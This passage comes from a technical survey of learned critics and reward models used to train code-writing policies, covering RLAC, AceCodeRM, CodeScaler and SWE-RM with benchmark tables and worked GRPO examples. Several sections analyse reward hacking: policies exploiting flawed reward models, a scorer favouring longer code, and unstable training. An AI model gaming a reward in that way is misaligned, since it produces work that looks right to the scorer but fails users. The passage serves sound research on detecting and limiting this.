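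Given one passing and one failing program, the critic scored the passing one higher only about 73% of the time (an AUC of about 0.73). An untrained model with a prompt reached 60%, and it often predicted that plausible but wrong programs would pass. Training with the critic helped most with errors that are visible in the code. On a sample of 250 problems, wrong imports and misused library functions fell by about a third compared with training on tests alone, while errors in the underlying algorithm fell by about a sixth.

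One of the reported figures doesn't fit with the others. Cao and He write that the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results rose to 0.71 during training. For a large set of programs with no tied scores, of which a share $p$ passes, the two measures are related by

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$$

With an AUC of 0.73, the correlation can't exceed about 0.4. The paper may have calculated the correlation separately for each problem, where ranking programs is easier, and then averaged the results. It doesn't state whether it did, so it's unclear how strongly the critic influenced a typical group.

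### A critic that has to produce a failing test

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic's task is to propose an input that should make a program fail, rather than to score the program. A separate validator then runs the program on that input.

The idea starts from what it means for a program to be correct. It has to pass every possible test, which is the same as passing the one it is most likely to fail. A critic that could always find that test would make the rest unnecessary. Let $R(a, c)$ be 1 if program $a$ gives the right output on test $c$ and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ tries to raise the expected value of $R$, while the critic $\pi_c$ tries to lower it:

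$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; c \sim \pi_c}\big[R(a, c)\big]$$

In the coding experiments, the policy writes eight programs per problem and the critic proposes two tests for each program. The critic writes only the test's input and has no access to a reference solution. The validator runs the reference on that input to check whether the input is valid and to get the expected output, then compares that with the output of the policy's program. Both models train on pairs of examples. The policy learns to prefer programs that passed the critic's tests over programs that failed them, and the critic learns to prefer tests that the program failed over tests that it passed or that were invalid.

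In one published example, a drawing program needs a function that resizes a canvas and fills the new area with empty pixels. The policy's version returns a blank canvas of the new size, losing the drawing. Before training, the critic's test resized an empty canvas, which can't reveal the bug because the correct result is also blank. After training, its test enlarged a canvas of four filled pixels, which exposes the bug.

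If the critic suspects a bug that isn't there, the program's output still matches the reference's, so the validator lets the program keep its reward. A wrong objection therefore can't cause a false reject, as long as the reference is right. False accepts are still possible, because a program with a bug gets full reward if the critic doesn't find an input that triggers it.

The validator's judgments then depend on the reference solutions. The training set had none, so Wu and colleagues used another language model's solutions that passed the existing tests. If such a solution mishandles a case that those tests miss, the validator will penalise a program that handles it correctly. In the canvas example, a reference that also returned a blank canvas would have hidden the bug. Using GPT-4o to write the references gave almost the same results, which suggests that the choice of model made little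 difference. In a separate experiment on writing biographies, the researchers replaced the validator's answers with random ones, and training made the policy slightly less accurate.

### Results with the adversarial critic

Wu and colleagues compared their method with two others from an earlier project called AceCoder. One used test results as the reward, and the other used a reward model trained on about 300,000 pairs of better and worse programs. The table gives the average score over nine benchmark results for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one without and one with training to follow instructions:

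| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model in place of tests | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial critic with validator | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The adversarial critic beat ordinary tests by less than one point in both cases, and the methods also differ in their training algorithms. The amount of training differs more strikingly. Wu and colleagues used 2,000 problems and ran about 192,000 tests, while training on test results used 22,000 problems and about 7.9 million tests.

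The reward model made the base model worse, which Wu and colleagues call reward hacking. They argue that the reward model had learned from incomplete tests and could not adapt as the policy began to write programs unlike those in the reward model's training data. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how the reward model's accuracy changed during training.

They did measure this for their own critic. When they kept it fixed, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training. Its proposals had become small variations on earlier ones. Some of the fall could be because the policy had fewer bugs left to find. But when the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%, even though the policy was slightly better. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a fixed critic becomes less effective as the policy trains.

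The effect on the policy is less certain. The policy reached 92.1% on HumanEval when trained against the fixed critic and 93.3% when trained against the updated one, a difference of two problems.

### What running the code costs

Execution limits the harm a wrong critic can do, but how much depends on the design. CodeRL's training critic can't make a failing program count as a success. ExecuCritic's critic can make a failing program more likely, but mainly in groups where its other judgements agree with the tests. The adversarial critic can miss a bug but can't report one that doesn't exist.

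All of these methods, however, need code that runs and a reliable way to check its output. ExecuCritic needs tests for every training problem and runs every program the policy writes during training, so its critic replaces sandbox runs only at test time, when it reduced the number of runs per solved software issue from 18.6 to 10.7. The adversarial critic needs far fewer tests, but Wu and colleagues point out that each test takes little compute for short programs like theirs. Running fewer tests would matter more for a large repository, but someone would still have to install the project and provide a trusted solution that runs. SWE-RL was able to train on pull requests that had no working environment, which none of these methods can do.

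## A reward model that replaces the tests: CodeScaler

CodeRL and ExecuCritic used critics to help train a policy, but still used tests to determine which programs had succeeded. In February 2026, Zhu and colleagues released CodeScaler, a reward model that replaces those tests. They trained it on test results, then used its scores as the only reward for new policies, without running the programs those policies wrote. Earlier attempts to do this had given mixed results.

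### Earlier attempts to replace the tests

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built AceCodeRM, the reward model that Wu and colleagues compared with their adversarial critic. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for each of 124,000 programming questions, and Zeng's team discarded every test that a stronger model's solution failed. This left 87,000 questions with about 16 tests each. The team used these tests to choose the better and worse program in each of AceCodeRM's training pairs.

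They then trained three policies twice, once with AceCodeRM's score as the reward and once with the tests. The table gives averages over nine benchmark results:

| Policy | Before training | AceCodeRM | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Training with tests worked better for both coding models, and training with AceCodeRM worked slightly better for the general-purpose one. The largest gap is for the coding base model. In Zeng and colleagues' evaluation, AceCodeRM improved that model from a starting score of 44.4, though by less than the tests did. AceCodeRM looks harmful in Wu and colleagues' results because they list the model at 50.8 before training. The gains in Zeng and colleagues' evaluation came almost entirely from the short functions in HumanEval and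 MBPP. Four of the other five scores fell, including LiveCodeBench, which went from 28.7 to 25.7. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but they don't show the reward rising while accuracy fell.

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided such models when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), gives two reasons: a neural reward model (a trained network rather than a fixed rule) may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process. For programming problems, DeepSeek used tests instead.

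The report's only detailed example of reward hacking is a graph in an appendix, which shows a policy's reward rising while its performance on Codeforces contest problems falls. That reward came from a model trained to judge whether answers were helpful. It's unsurprising that optimising for helpfulness can damage programming ability, and the example provides little evidence about a reward model trained on test results.

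DeepSeek had reported success with that kind of reward model about seven months earlier. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) explains that some of its training problems had too few tests to cover every case, so a pass or fail result could be misleading. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on those results and used its scores in reinforcement learning. On the company's own sets of LeetCode problems, this clearly beat using the results directly. Both reports may be right, since a reward model could make up for gaps in the tests during a short run and still be open to exploitation in a much longer one.

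### Learning from pairs of programs

To collect training data for CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with ordinary tests. The policy wrote eight programs at a time for problems in DeepCoder, the set of 24,000 problems with verified tests. They kept the programs from training steps 101 to 250 and paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one. This produced 52,574 pairs.

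CodeScaler trains its reward model on the policy's own programs, which contain the mistakes that such a policy makes. RLCF's discriminator also trained on the policy's programs, but it learned to separate them from human code. CodeScaler's labels depend only on the tests, so a correct program counts as a good example even if no human would have written it that way.

CodeScaler learns from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let $r(q, c)$ be the score that the reward model gives program $c$ for problem $q$. The method turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the passing program $c^+$ is better than the failing program $c^-$:

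$$P(c^+ \succ c^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q, c^+) - r(q, c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, c^+) - r(q, c^-)\big)$$

If both programs have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the passing program is 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it is 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart about six times as hard as when it is 2 points ahead. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

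The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of programs for the same problem. Adding 10 to all of those scores would not change the loss, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning.

Zhu and colleagues started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (SkyworkRM), a reward model that already scored answers to many kinds of question, rather than from an ordinary language model. They also added negatives by pairing problems with code for other problems, as Jain and colleagues had done for RLCF's discriminator. This was meant to stop a policy from earning a high score with good code that doesn't address the problem.

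Adding these extra negatives, equal to about 30% of the original number of pairs, lowered the average score for code that solved the wrong problem from −6.87 to −14.85. On a held-out test set that included such code, the probability of ranking a good example above a bad one rose from 91.1% to 99.0%. Raising the proportion to 50% did not improve ranking further. Code that solves the wrong problem is easy to detect, however, so the 99.0% doesn't show how accurate CodeScaler is on programs with one subtle bug.

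### From a score to a reward

Tests reject broken code automatically, but a reward model might give a high score to a program that looks sensible and can't even run. Zhu and colleagues therefore check each answer before scoring it. The answer must contain exactly one block of code, and Python must be able to parse that code into a syntax tree. If $z$ is CodeScaler's score, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + e^{z}) & \text{if the code is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

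The transformation is needed because raw scores can be negative. When training began, about 32% of the 8-billion-parameter policy's scores were below zero. If invalid code earned 0 and valid code kept its raw score, a policy could do better by writing something unparseable than by making an honest but poor attempt. The logarithm keeps every valid program above zero:

| Raw score $z$ | Reward if valid |
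|---|---|
| −7 | 0.001 |
| −2 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4.02 |
| 11 | 11.00 |

The transformation hardly changes high scores and shrinks low ones towards zero, though they never reach it. It keeps valid programs in the same order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. A program that parses but does nothing useful still passes the check.

The policy trains with GRPO and a small penalty for drifting from its starting model. Some recent methods omit this penalty, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made training with a reward model more stable. The share of invalid answers first rose to between 30% and 37%, then fell by step 250 to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

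Part of CodeScaler's success comes from these checks. Adding them to SkyworkRM raised the average score of the policy it trained from 29.33 to about 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler while keeping the checks raised the score to 38.56, so the additional training on pairs accounts for roughly 70% of the total gain.

### Results against tests

Zhu and colleagues trained both policies on DeepCoder with four different rewards. They evaluated them on LiveCodeBench, MBPP and two further sets of contest problems, CodeContests and CodeForces. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests, with eight attempts per problem, averaged over the four benchmarks:

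| Reward | 8-billion policy | 14-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler was the only reward model to outperform tests as a reward. For the smaller policy, more than half of its lead came from CodeForces, where the policy scored 19.61 with CodeScaler and 16.43 with tests. The two rewards were practically tied on MBPP.

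CodeScaler has a bigger lead with the larger policy, more than four points, but part of it comes from the test-based run's surprisingly low score on MBPP. That run scored 75.45, slightly below the smaller policy trained the same way, while CodeScaler's policy scored 81.61. Without MBPP, the larger policy averages 30.59 with CodeScaler and 27.01 with tests. The difference is still clear, but the paper gives no range over repeated training runs.

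The comparison with the other reward models is less fair. The SkyworkRM policies were trained without the validity check and the transformation, and the published comparison doesn't include AceCodeRM with them added. Adding them to SkyworkRM raised the score by nearly three points. A similar gain would leave AceCodeRM behind the tests on the smaller policy but slightly ahead on the larger one.

CodeScaler also had an advantage over the tests that the table hides. It had already trained on test results for the same DeepCoder problems, and the new policy then used those problems again. The run that produced those results doesn't count towards the cost of the CodeScaler policy. A cleaner comparison uses problems that CodeScaler had not trained on, from the machine-made collections KodCode and rStarCoder:

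| Training problems | 8-billion, tests | 8-billion, CodeScaler | 14-billion, tests | 14-billion, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler won all six comparisons, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But its lead was no larger on KodCode and rStarCoder, where the tests were weakest. That is odd if CodeScaler's main benefit is making up for poor tests.

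Zhu and colleagues credit the graded score instead. CodeScaler can rank eight programs even when all pass or all fail, so groups that would give no training signal with tests still update the model. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that CodeScaler corrects for bad tests, though its prior exposure to the DeepCoder problems may also have contributed.

### Adding problems without tests

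A reward model can in principle score programs for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 20,000 new problems by combining concepts, such as graph theory and modular arithmetic, from existing ones. They added these to DeepCoder and trained the 8-billion-parameter policy from the beginning on all 44,000 problems.

With CodeScaler, the policy's average reached 39.60, which the paper describes as a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained policy. Training on DeepCoder alone had already given 38.56, so adding 20,000 new problems contributed only about one point of that gain. The CodeForces score rose from 19.61 to 22.18, and the CodeContests score fell slightly.

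The other reward models did not work well on the larger set. Training with SkyworkRM collapsed, with the policy's answers becoming extremely long and their rewards dropping rapidly. This wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, since the reward fell too. The best checkpoint from before the collapse scored 30.98. With AceCodeRM, performance declined steadily during training and the policy scored 32.43, below the 33.19 it reached when trained on DeepCoder alone.

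CodeScaler also saves time, mostly because it doesn't need to write tests. Zhu and colleagues compared it with CURE, a method that writes tests for each problem and picks the program that passes the most. Choosing among eight programs took 0.31 seconds per problem with CodeScaler and 3.20 seconds with CURE, about ten times as long. CURE spent about two-thirds of that time writing the tests. Running them took about 1.1 seconds per problem, so where tests already exist, CodeScaler would be only about 3.5 times as fast.

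### Which programs should count as right

AceCodeRM and CodeScaler both learned from pairs of programs, but their pairs followed different rules. For AceCodeRM, Zeng and colleagues required the better program to pass more than 80% of the tests and to lead the worse one by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that passed no tests, because these often failed for trivial reasons such as a missing package.

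With 16 tests, a program that passes only 13 can be the better one in a pair. No program that passes ten or more can be the worse one, because even a perfect program would score less than 40 percentage points higher. AceCodeRM's training data therefore included many almost-correct programs as the better one in a pair and none as the worse one. This gave the model little training in distinguishing a correct program from one with a bug in an unusual case.

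CodeScaler's rule is stricter, with a single failed test making a program a negative. To see whether this mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained another version that treated programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of the tests. They then used each version to train the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Programs treated as correct | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
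| Those that pass every test | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |
| Those that pass more than 70% | 24.20 | 35.04 | 71.09 | 21.44 | 37.94 |

The looser rule lowered the average, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that nearly passing programs add noise because they may still contain logical errors. This is plausible, but it rests almost entirely on MBPP. On CodeContests and CodeForces, the looser rule did better by one to two points. Fully correct programs are rarer on hard problems, so nearly passing ones may provide useful examples there. When choosing among eight finished programs, the stricter version averaged slightly higher, at 42.88% compared with 42.41%.

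The quality of the tests had a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues trained another reward model on programs and test results from KodCode, then used both models to train policies on rStarCoder. The one trained on KodCode did worse on all three benchmarks for which they report results:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, trained on DeepCoder results | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
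| Same method, trained on KodCode results | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

On both CodeContests and CodeForces, the reward model trained on KodCode also did worse than rStarCoder's tests. So a reward model can replace the tests when training a policy, but training the reward model itself seems to require good tests.

An rStarCoder problem shows how a weak test suite produces a wrong label. The task is to count the ways to plant a flowerbed so that it has exactly $n$ flowers of the same type in a row, where $n$ can be as high as 30. The tests stop at $n = 9$. One program explores two options for almost every position without saving intermediate results. At $n = 9$ it quickly finishes because it follows at most about 33,000 paths. At $n = 30$ there could be as many as about $10^{17}$ paths, and the program would not finish in any practical amount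 of time. It still passes every test, so a reward model trained on those results would learn from it as a good example.

### How accurate CodeScaler is

CodeScaler scored a randomly chosen correct program higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average, and incorrect ones scored 3.77. Within groups of programs for the same problem, the highest-scoring program was correct 79.8% of the time.

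These figures are hard to compare with others because Zhu and colleagues measured them on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder problems during training, and CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same model and problems. The paper mentions a held-out set only for its experiment on code for the wrong problem, not for this measurement. CodeScaler may have trained on some of the programs it was tested on, and it had at least trained on other solutions to the same problems. Its accuracy on new problems could be noticeably lower.

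The 79.8% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 60% of the programs in a typical group were correct, picking one at random would succeed 60% of the time. The paper doesn't report the share of correct programs. The 87.9% has a similar weakness if the two programs in a pair could come from different problems. A reward model that generally gave higher scores on easy problems would then do well without being able to rank programs for the same problem, which is the only ranking GRPO uses.

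Better evidence comes from best-of-N selection on separate benchmarks, in which a policy writes several programs and the reward model picks one. On the 239 CodeContests problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 15.90% with a single attempt and 21.76% when CodeScaler picked one of eight programs. With AceCodeRM picking, it solved 20.08%, or four fewer problems than with CodeScaler. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share rose from 18.41% to 25.10% with CodeScaler, three problems more than with AceCodeRM. So CodeScaler is useful for programs from unfamiliar models, but its lead over AceCodeRM on them is small.

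Skill at picking programs is also a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. Zhu and colleagues built smaller versions of CodeScaler and compared all the reward models in three ways. RM-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two answers in conversation, mathematics, code and safety:

| Reward model | Average of the policy it trained | Best of eight | RM-Bench |
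|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8 billion | 29.33 | 41.17 | 81.46 |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 33.19 | 40.48 | 72.20 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 35.40 | 38.16 | 78.83 |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 37.20 | 39.82 | 82.86 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 38.56 | 44.15 | 84.05 |

The smallest CodeScaler was three points worse than SkyworkRM at picking one of eight programs, yet the policy trained with it scored six points higher than the one trained with SkyworkRM. The validity check explains only part of this, because SkyworkRM with the check still reached only about 32.0. The rest is probably because best-of-N selection uses programs from a fixed policy, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever earns a high score. A blind spot that rarely affects the choice among eight programs can therefore matter much more in training.

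### The programs it misjudges

Zhu and colleagues also looked at groups that contained both correct and incorrect programs. The highest-scoring program was wrong in 347 of these groups, and the lowest-scoring program was right in 166.

The wrong programs ranked first were on average 28% longer than the right programs ranked first in other groups, and contained 37% more keywords associated with algorithms. The right programs ranked last came from answers half as long as the answers containing wrong programs ranked last, and they used recursion more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length as a sign of quality and undervalues short, well-organised solutions.

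In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that moves all the black balls in a row of black and white balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters goes through the row from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already passed. It received a score of 3.97. An incorrect program of 661 characters does the same from right to left, which gives the number of swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. It received a score of 7.53.

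The longer program has a comment for almost every step, and its comments and variable names fit the task. Its only error is that it gets the direction wrong. A row with a white ball followed by a black one needs no swaps, but the program returns 1. A reader could find the mistake by trying that case.

The averages are weaker evidence of a bias towards length than this example suggests, because they compare programs for different problems. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, and the top-scoring program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. That could make the wrong top-scoring programs longer even if length had no effect on the score. The same answers contained 38% more written reasoning before the code, but CodeScaler scores only the extracted code, so that reasoning can't have directly affected the score. Isolating the effect of length would require lengthening a program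 without changing what it does and scoring both versions.

### How training enlarges a scoring error

A scoring error in reinforcement learning changes the policy, whereas in best-of-N selection it spoils only one answer. GRPO can also amplify the error.

Take a group of eight programs. A wrong program gets a score of 12, a right one gets 11, and six other wrong programs get 4. These are realistic values, since correct programs averaged about 11 in Zhu and colleagues' measurements and incorrect ones about 4. With a group average of 5.875 and a standard deviation of about 3.26, GRPO turns the scores into these adjusted values, called advantages:

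| Program | Score | Advantage with these scores | Advantage with a correct test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but overrated | 12 | 1.88 | −0.38 |
| Right | 11 | 1.57 | 2.65 |
| Each of the other six | 4 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The reward model scored the right program above six of the seven wrong ones, but it scored the seventh one point above the right program. Because of this small mistake, training raises the probability of that wrong program the most, whereas rewards from tests would have lowered it. The right program also becomes more likely, so the policy may well improve at first.

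The scoring error matters more as the policy improves. Suppose training removes the weak programs, and a later group contains four copies of the overrated program and four of the right one. The average score is now 11.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong programs get an advantage of +1 and the right ones get −1, the opposite of what tests would give. Each program's score is unchanged, but the one-point error, which had little effect before, now determines the entire training signal.

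Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges meaningless differences. If eight programs are all wrong, and one scores 4.2 while the others score 4.0, the first gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct program would get from tests if the other seven failed. The graded score lets CodeScaler learn from hard problems, but it can also make tiny, accidental differences produce updates as large as those from real differences in correctness.

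As with the equivalence judge, the main danger is an error that recurs across problems, such as a preference for longer code or more comments. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows any change in the policy, whether helpful or harmful.

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of this by extending one run from 250 to 650 steps. Both CodeScaler's average score and the policy's pass@1 rose throughout. If the policy had increasingly produced overrated programs, pass@1 should have levelled off or fallen while the score kept rising. The rise in both is good evidence against severe reward hacking for that policy and that number of steps.

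The run used DeepCoder, though, where CodeScaler had the most relevant training. The 44,000-problem set would have been a harder test, because nearly half of its problems were new to CodeScaler. Pass@1 can also rise while the reward model gradually loses accuracy, as long as it still ranks more programs correctly than incorrectly. Wu and colleagues checked their critic for this by measuring how often its tests exposed real errors as training went on. The equivalent check for CodeScaler would measure its ranking accuracy on programs from step 650, but the paper reports only a single overall accuracy figure.

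## Scoring patches to whole repositories: SWE-RM and R4P

CodeScaler scores short, standalone programs. A patch to a real project may be three lines long and depend on thousands of lines that it doesn't change, so a scorer that reads only the patch lacks information about how the rest of the code behaves. The agent that wrote the patch also took many steps, such as searching files, running commands and revising its edits. The record of those steps, called a trajectory, is often tens of thousands of tokens long.

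Tests are also harder to get. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, collected pull requests from Python projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub. Of those that met their quality criteria, only about 28% included changes to tests. (Elsewhere they give 28% as the share without tests, but the count in their appendix supports 28% with tests.) Each issue also needs its own environment, which takes about seven minutes of human work to build even with a language model's help. A training step with 64 issues and eight attempts at each needs 512 environments at once, and they tend to crash under that load.

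To make up for the missing context, SWE-RM reads the agent's whole trajectory, while R4P ignores it and compares several patches for the same issue. Unlike Ugare and Chandra's judge, neither reward model has access to the developers' patch.

### How SWE-RM scores a trajectory

Shum and colleagues released SWE-RM in December 2025. It is a language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Its input contains the issue, every action the agent took, every response the agent received and the final patch. The prompt then asks whether the agent resolved the issue, and the model answers with a single token, YES or NO. The score is

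$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

To train SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 and the Flash and Max versions of Qwen3-Coder. About 100,000 of these, from roughly 170 repositories, were usable. They labelled a trajectory YES if its patch passed the tests that the developers' fix had made pass, and NO otherwise. Training minimised the negative log probability the model gave to the right label. Like CodeScaler, SWE-RM learned from test results, but from single attempts instead of pairs.

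Most earlier scorers of this kind had a context limit of 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the trajectories in Shum and colleagues' evaluation fit within it. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens let the model score all of them, and the share of issues resolved by picking the best of 32 attempts rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentSift* that scoring 16 trajectories for one issue with a similar model took about 850,000 tokens, as many as the agent had used to produce them. They then used internal states that the policy had already computed to discard half the trajectories before scoring. This cut the tokens used for checking, including writing tests, by 62% without lowering the share of issues resolved.

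### What the training data changed

Shum and colleagues tested each version of their scorer on 16,000 trajectories, 32 for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They measured how many issues the highest-scoring trajectories resolved, and the AUC, which is how often a successful trajectory outscored a failed one.

Their other measure was calibration. A scorer is calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that 70% of the trajectories with a score of 0.7 succeed. To measure the error, they sorted the scores into ten bins and calculated

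$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share successful in bin } m - \text{average score in bin } m\,\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of trajectories in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. If the trajectories in one bin score 0.9 on average and only 60% of them succeeded, that bin has a gap of 0.3.

When trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, the scorer could choose worse patches as the number of attempts grew, because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong patch with an unusually high score. With more than 20,000 examples, it generally chose better patches from larger groups. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection only slightly but kept improving calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

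In another experiment, they kept the amount of data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed trajectories:

| Successes to failures | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | Resolved, best of 32, Flash | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 |
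| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 |

The ratio hardly affected AUC or selection, but it changed the calibration error by a factor of more than four. Part of the reason is probably that a scorer trained on eight failures for every success learns to predict failure, while Flash resolved about 52% of the issues in a single attempt and Max 67%. The error at 1:8 is larger for Max, as this explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, 2:1 suits policies that usually succeed, and a scorer trained at that ratio could overrate patches from a policy that usually fails.

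The source of the data mattered less. Among single collections, SWE-rebench gave the best AUC and selection. SWE-smith gave the lowest calibration error, at 0.033 for Flash, but selecting patches with the scorer trained on it resolved 58.4% of issues, compared with 61.2% for SWE-rebench. A scorer trained on both collections plus SWE-Gym matched the SWE-rebench scorer at selection and had a slightly lower calibration error. Shum and colleagues chose a mixture of mostly SWE-rebench data, which is a reasonable compromise, although many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

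### Why a good picker can be a poor reward

Zhu and colleagues found that how well a reward model picks programs is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Shum and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which two early versions of their scorer performed almost equally well at selection, raising the share of issues resolved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one version produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The version that made training collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other's and a calibration error about three times as large.

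Selection depends only on which attempt comes first, but training uses every score. Suppose two scorers judge the same four patches, and GRPO converts their scores into advantages:

| Patch | Score from A | Advantage from A | Score from B | Advantage from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −1.13 | 0.10 | −1.72 |

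Both scorers rank the patches in the same order, with the correct ones on top, so they are equally good at picking a correct patch. But B gives a wrong patch a score of 0.85, and training with B makes the model more likely to produce that patch.

Not every calibration error does this. If A halved all its scores, it would be badly calibrated, but the advantages would stay the same because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. GSPO, the variant that Shum and colleagues used, does the same. So poor calibration does harm when it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between attempts at the same issue, or when the score is added to something with a fixed scale, such as a test result.

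Good calibration isn't enough either. If half of all attempts succeed, a scorer that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from. This is a counterexample to part of Shum and colleagues' theoretical argument, that a calibrated reward produces on average the same update as the true result would. The average updates are guaranteed to match only if the score equals each individual trajectory's probability of success, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

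The experiment also can't show whether calibration or AUC caused the collapse. Both scorers had 20,000 training examples, but the stable one was trained on trajectories from several policies and collections, with two successes per failure. The other was trained on one collection, with four failures per success and no trajectories from the policies it would score.

Shum and colleagues calculated these AUC figures across all issues together, so, like CodeScaler's 87.9%, they may partly reflect how well a scorer recognises easy issues. An older scorer from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776 on Flash's trajectories, nearly the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. But when each scorer chose among 32 attempts per issue, the older scorer's choices resolved 51.2% of issues, no better than a single attempt, while SWE-RM's resolved 62.0%. The older scorer's 32,000-token limit may also have lowered its result.

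### Training a policy with SWE-RM

Tests remained part of the reward in the main experiment. With $s$ as SWE-RM's score, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a patch that passes gets at least 1 and a patch that fails gets at most 1. A failing patch therefore cannot outscore a passing one, which Masud and colleagues describe as a problem with weighted sums. SWE-RM's score only affects the ranking within each group. When all 16 attempts at an issue run to the end and fail, its score provides the entire training signal.

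The policy trained with this combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. That is 15 more issues, from what appears to be a single run of each. With SWE-RM's score alone, the policy improved faster at first but ended up weaker than with the combined reward. Shum and colleagues also tested the policies on other benchmarks, three with software issues and one, Terminal Bench, with tasks for the command line:

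| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

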